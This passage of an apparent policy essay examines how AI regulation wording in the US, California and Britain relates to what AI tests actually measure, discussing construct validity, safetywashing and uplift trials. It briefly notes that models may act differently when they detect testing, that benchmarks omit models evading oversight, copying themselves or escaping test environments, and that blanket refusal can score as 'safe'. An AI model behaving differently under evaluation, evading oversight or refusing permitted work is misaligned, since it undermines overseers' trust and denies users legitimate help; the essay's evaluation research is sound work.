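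The old style of phrase is still in use. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Reliable" and "robust" also appear in his 2019 order, and "controllable" appears in China's 2017 plan.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Order 14409 says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as a licensing system in practice, and adds that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at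 the government's request. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, which it says showed advanced cyber capabilities.

The episode is hard to place on the scale of obligation. Officially, the United States remains at the first degree for frontier models, since no federal law requires developers to test them. Yet the government imposed a harsher consequence than any the EU had used by then, without publishing a test or pass mark. After those 19 days, developers have a strong reason to volunteer for the NSA's benchmark.

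American testing is hard to predict from official wording. In June 2026 the government promised not to require permission, but then withheld permission anyway. "Security" gave officials a reason to act, but they used export powers unrelated to AI strategies, and they could have used the same powers under a slogan about dominance.

### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government's vocabulary (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the new term became the preferred one in official documents and communications. Technology executives signed a separate accord that day. The Associated Press later described a voluntary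 safety pact from September under which Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and noted that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

This change in wording is about as close as politics gets to a controlled experiment on whether words shape tests. The president and agencies stayed the same, and the order covered websites, reports and policy documents but left existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The testing center's task list did not change. NIST edited its topic page the next day but kept its risk framework on it. However, two months is a short time, and this case is better evidence about replacing nouns than about replacing adjectives such as "safe".

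The order could still affect testing through a legal definition, which Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). American laws and orders have mostly defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This definition covers software that ranks job applicants or flags tax returns. If Congress or OMB limited "super intelligence" to systems that outperform human experts, and then attached the testing duties to that definition, the duties would no longer cover most of the government's own software.

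### California's move from "safe" to "transparent"

California also changed the wording of its AI legislation. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, whose title paired "safe" with "secure". The bill would have required developers of very large models to assess before release whether the models could cause critical harm, to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

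California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's revoked order. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious incidents to the state and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

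*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. That barely puts California at the second degree of obligation, because the law refers to assessing risks but doesn't specify how much of the assessment must involve running the model. A developer that reported "low risk" after a few days of weak attacks would face criticism but might still comply with the law.

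California's obligations did weaken when the bill's title changed, and the obvious reason is Newsom's veto of the first bill. Companies and several members of Congress had lobbied against it, and the sponsor wrote a second one that could survive. The duties changed first, and the drafters then chose the word "transparency," which describes the weaker law accurately.

SB 53 is also the firmest American testing rule for frontier models at the end of 2026, though its title doesn't mention safety. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to Ziosi. The numerical threshold that accompanied the abandoned federal phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" is now in force in California.

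### Britain drops bias

On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

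This changed the institute's stated scope. When the government introduced the institute in November 2023, it planned to evaluate dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of systems, and loss of control. The effects on society explicitly included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute's early findings, published in February 2024, included a small case study of bias in a language model's career advice.

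Bias had been a minor subject in the published tests well before the February 2025 announcement. In May 2024 the institute released results for five large models, covering chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act as agents, and resistance to attempts to get around safeguards. The joint tests with the Americans that winter covered similar ground. The model evaluations published after February 2025 show no obvious difference from the earlier ones.

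| Subject | Plans, November 2023 | Model test results, 2024 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly, through tests of agents | Yes |
| Persuasion and other effects on society | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | One early case study | Excluded as a focus |
| Criminal misuse | Yes | Partly | Yes, with its own team |

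The institute still does some work that is only loosely connected with security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots alongside hacking and biology. If the new name had determined the programme, those studies would have been in doubt too. The government had specifically told the institute to leave bias alone, and that instruction explains the absence of work on bias better than the word "security" does.

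No other body in Britain has taken over testing frontier models for bias. The equality and data protection regulators can investigate an employer or a bank that uses a discriminatory system, but Britain does not require the developer to test for bias before the system is used.

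## Whether the tests measure what the words promise

The American and British institutes changed their names but kept testing much the same things, so a test's label is weak evidence of what it measures. Evaluators have to check separately for construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the property it is named after, and they often don't. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the American testing center, that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a count of correct answers to maths problems. A model that had seen those problems in training could score well without much reasoning.

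### A borrowed method

Psychologists and political scientists have worried about construct validity for decades. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied those fields' methods to research on algorithms. Researchers can't observe fairness, medical need or the risk of reoffending directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach attribute many of the harms algorithms cause to mismatches between these properties and the measures that stand in for them.

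One of their cases is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Its cost predictions were fairly accurate, so a test of their accuracy would have missed the problem.

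Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. The table applies them to a common metric for "safe", the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Kind of validity | What to check | Refusal rate as a measure of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the metric looks plausible | It does, since a safe chatbot shouldn't help a poisoner |
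| Content | Whether it covers the whole property | It leaves out dangerous mistakes in answers to innocent questions |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with accepted measures of the same property | Compare it with the judgement of skilled attackers |
| Discriminant | Whether it picks up some other property | A chatbot that refuses everything gets full marks |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related outcomes outside the test | Compare it with incidents after release |
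| Hypothesis | Whether it moves as theory suggests | It should fall when the developer removes the safeguards |
| Consequential | What happens once people rely on it | Developers may train models to refuse the listed requests and little else |

Wallach and a larger group extended the method to chatbots and similar systems in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate four levels: the broad concept with all the meanings people attach to it, an explicit definition, the instrument (such as a set of prompts with scoring rules), and the measurements. Evaluators tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument without writing a definition. If two people then disagree about a score, they can't tell whether they disagree about what "safe" means or about how well the prompts capture it. An explicit definition also gives politicians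 and affected people something they can debate, since most of them will have little to say about a scoring script.

### Two ways to measure "safe"

NIST's risk framework uses an international definition of "safe", under which a system should not, in defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Two sensible evaluators could accept that definition and still rank the same two chatbots in opposite orders. The numbers below are invented.

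| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 98% | 94% |
| Medical questions answered with a dangerous mistake | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Malicious requests fulfilled, out of 1,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Dangerous mistakes, out of 100,000 medical questions | 800 | 200 |

Model A is safer than Model B when safety is measured by refusal rate, but less safe when it is measured by the rate of medical mistakes. Suppose a million requests in ordinary use include 1,000 malicious ones and 100,000 medical questions. Model A would then fulfill 40 fewer malicious requests than Model B but make 600 more dangerous medical mistakes. It is therefore safer overall only if fulfilling a malicious request does, on average, more than 15 times as much harm as a dangerous medical mistake (600 divided by 40).

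That may well be true if the malicious requests are about nerve gas, but it is probably false if they are about shoplifting. The answer also depends on who uses the chatbot. On a hospital's website, perhaps only 10 requests in a million would be malicious, so the ratio would have to be above 1,500. A regulator who prescribes one of the two metrics is making assumptions about how harmful the malicious requests are and who uses the chatbot, even if no one has done the calculation.

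Models may also behave differently when they can tell that somebody is testing them, so neither percentage is certain to hold in ordinary use.

### What researchers mean by the same words

Regulators who need a metric usually turn to researchers, so it matters whether the two groups use words the same way. Three Georgetown University researchers examined this in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) and again in a 2024 study by Toney-Wails and colleagues, which compared policy documents from five countries.

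Both studies start from the same 2.3 million AI papers published between 2010 and 2021. Of these, 322,209 (about 14%) had at least one of 13 keywords from NIST's framework in the title or abstract. The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. For the 2024 study, they also annotated ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States.

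Six terms recurred in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Researchers had other priorities. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and only 276 mentioned accountability, the least used of the 13 terms counted.

| Keyword | How the 50 most cited papers of 2021 used it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half meant the reliability of an AI method; about a third used AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
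| Safety | About half meant the safety of AI; the other half used AI to make something else safer, such as a building site |
| Security | About half used AI on security problems elsewhere; eight mentioned security in passing, for example "food security" |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds meant a technical ingredient that a model needs in order to learn; the rest meant racial or gender bias |
| Accountability | Most discussed the concept or its importance and proposed no way to achieve it |

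If 25 of the 50 papers in the security row apply AI to other systems and eight mention security in passing, about 17 deal with securing AI itself. An official who counted papers on "AI security" to judge whether the field was ready for a testing rule could overestimate the relevant research threefold. This estimate is rough because the researchers don't claim that the most cited papers represent the rest.

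The 2023 study warned that policymakers and researchers may be talking past each other. The 2024 study found "broad agreement" and suggested that the remaining differences could be overcome. The studies share authors, papers and the review of 650 abstracts, so their findings aren't independent. The findings are also compatible, because people can define "security" in much the same way and still mostly write about the security of different things.

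Small differences in definition can lead test designers to very different metrics. Toney-Wails and colleagues found that four of the five countries include discrimination in their idea of fairness. Canada relies on procedural fairness, which entitles an applicant to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing, reasons and a decision without undue delay. A benefits system could approve men and women at identical rates but never tell rejected applicants why. It would have a perfect impact ratio and pass New York's kind of test, but it would not meet Canada's definition of fairness because it gave no reasons.

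The gap over accountability has probably narrowed since 2021. Probasco and colleagues also found that none of 11 leading AI conferences mentioned accountability in their calls for papers in 2019, while six did in 2023. But part of the gap will be hard to close, because accountability is mostly about people, and running a model reveals little about them.

### Which legal requirements have tests

Some researchers have tried to match each requirement of a law to a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models). An early attempt was *COMPL-AI Framework* by Guldimann, Spiridonov, Staab and colleagues (2024). They turned six of the principles in the EU AI Act's recitals into 18 technical requirements and tested 12 language models on 27 benchmarks. They found shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

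Developers have since replaced those models, but the exercise showed how much interpretation each step involves. The recitals impose no duties, and no regulator had approved the 18 requirements. A good score therefore meant that a model did well on one research group's interpretation of the Act, which did not establish that it complied.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani, Pierucci and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort nearly 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None concerned a model evading human oversight, copying itself or developing AI on its own, although loss of human control is one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice.

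The zero should be read with care because the study covered popular public benchmarks, while developers and government institutes do much of their testing for dangerous abilities with private tasks. A count of questions is also a crude measure of coverage. An exercise in which a model tries to break out of a test environment may take hours and reveal more about loss of control than thousands of multiple-choice questions, yet it would count as one item. The study therefore shares, to a small degree, the weakness it criticises. Its main point still holds, because outsiders who rely on public benchmarks can learn a lot about models' false answers but almost nothing about their ability to escape.

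A gap can start to close when the government chooses what to test instead of waiting for researchers to take an interest, as it did with chemistry. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it built with the American testing center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale has tested about 30 models on it. The models got about half the questions right, and the best about two-thirds. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

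Scale keeps the questions secret for much the same reason the government keeps its hacking benchmark secret. Secrecy protects the score, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions cover the right dangers.

### Safety scores that track ability

A test with "safety" in its title may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues checked for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to best account for the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

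Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch popular misconceptions. Scores on other tests, including some tests of bias, did not, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They recommend that researchers develop safety metrics that can be separated from capability.

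In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, such a benchmark lacks discriminant validity. If safety scores correlate with capability at 0.9 across models, capability accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in safety scores. A regulator who set a pass mark on that benchmark would mainly keep less capable models off the market, and next year's models would probably all pass even if nobody had worked on safety.

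A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure something relevant to safety. Better models presumably make fewer dangerous mistakes when answering medical questions, which makes patients safer. The correlation matters more when someone uses the score as evidence of effort on safety, or assumes that a model that avoids mistakes will also refuse to help a poisoner. A regulator who wants to know whether a model avoids mistakes and refuses harmful requests has to test for both.

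Later work found the same problem well beyond safety benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure disputed concepts such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", and only about 16% of the benchmark studies used statistical tests to compare models.

American officials have since started to write guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft open for comment until March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices to support validity are "only beginning to emerge". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that a companion publication criticised benchmark users for relying on implicit assumptions and conflating different measures of performance. It is easy to confuse a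 model's score on the questions in a test with its likely score on all the similar questions that people might ask.

Other governments have the same difficulty. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* reports that a network of testing bodies from nine countries and the EU has published a list of agreed practices and open questions. All this guidance is voluntary, and it came after several governments had written testing duties into law.

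### Uplift, a property narrow enough to specify

Uplift, the improvement that AI makes to people's performance, is a far narrower property than "safe", yet NIST has devoted a draft document to it. NIST announced the draft on 24 November 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Researchers have covered uplift in similar detail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines, each with a rationale and instructions, for experiments that randomly give AI to some people and withhold it from others.

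This much guidance is reasonable because an evaluator has to settle many questions before "uplift" refers to a single number. The choices below are invented examples for a study of whether a chatbot helps people with dangerous laboratory work.

| Decision | Possible choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People with one year of university chemistry | Experts may gain much less, or much more |
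| What the comparison group may use | A search engine but no chatbot | The gain looks larger if they only have a textbook |
| Which version of the AI | The model without its safeguards | A released version may refuse to help |
| The task | A harmless procedure that needs similar skills | Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon |
| What counts as success | A usable product within five days | Partial progress may also be dangerous |
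| Who judges | A chemist who doesn't know which group made it | Expectations can colour the judgement |

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 volunteers succeeded without a chatbot and 35 of 100 with one, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or about 6 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 27 points. With only 40 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −4 to 34 points, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the chatbot made no difference.

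The comparison group can matter as much as the sample size. Suppose only 5 of 100 people succeed with a textbook alone. The same chatbot then gives an uplift of 30 points, twice the earlier figure. Many developers' thresholds for dangerous capability refer to an increase in what people can do without stating whether those people already had an older AI model. As everyone gets used to chatbots, a comparison group without one becomes less realistic. If testers give that group one, measured uplift could fall even as the absolute danger stays the same or rises.

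DualChem is much cheaper. Its research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model, but the benchmark scores the model's answers and no novice takes part. A model could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and provide no uplift, because the answers are in any textbook or because a beginner can't put them into practice. A lower-scoring model could provide a lot if it is good at spotting a beginner's mistakes.

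Question banks are still useful because trials take many people and a lot of time. Running a trial on 30 models with 100 people each, plus one comparison group of 100, would take 3,100 volunteers, and developers would have replaced many of the models by the time the results came in. Evaluators could instead run trials on a few models and check whether those that score higher on the question bank also give people more help. If they do, the question bank has some predictive validity and can stand in for trials for a while, though evaluators would have to repeat the check as models and users change.

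### What is named and what is easy to count

Critics of AI testing often suspect that officials measure whatever is easy to count, and a good deal of evidence supports them. New York's auditors divide one selection rate by another, China's pass marks are percentages of acceptable answers, and public benchmarks are full of questions with an answer key. Accountability appears in nearly every policy document but has hardly any metrics.

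Ease of counting doesn't fully explain what gets measured. Governments pay for uplift trials and simulated break-ins even though they are slow and expensive, while the EU still has no set accuracy metric for hiring tools. Prior agreement on what counts as a failure seems to matter more, as in Canada, China and New York. When officials name a property that is harder to measure, such as loss of control, they mostly let the developer choose the metric. Developers then have a strong incentive to pick a cheap test that their model will pass, so the gap between the property named and what the test measures may be widest for the dangers that worry governments most.

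A single metric for "safe" would not close the gap between what tests measure and what the word promises, because an exam-marking tool and a surgical robot can be unsafe in different ways. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. According to the announcement, requirements and methods vary significantly between applications.

Easy metrics are often useful. An impact ratio of 0.4 is a good reason to investigate a hiring tool, even though a ratio of 1 doesn't make the tool fair. But it's a problem when a regulator or company reports the result under the name of a larger property, such as fairness or safety. Anyone can check and dispute the claim that a model refused 95% of 300 listed questions. A minister may prefer to say that the model is safe, even when that claim rests on the same test.

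Paired phrases also raise a problem of content validity, because almost every test measures one property at a time. Tests therefore tend to miss the combined meaning of "safe and ethical", which would include whether some groups face more danger than others. The 2024 American rules for federal agencies came closer than most to measuring it, because they combined performance tests with the fairness check that the government dropped in 2025.
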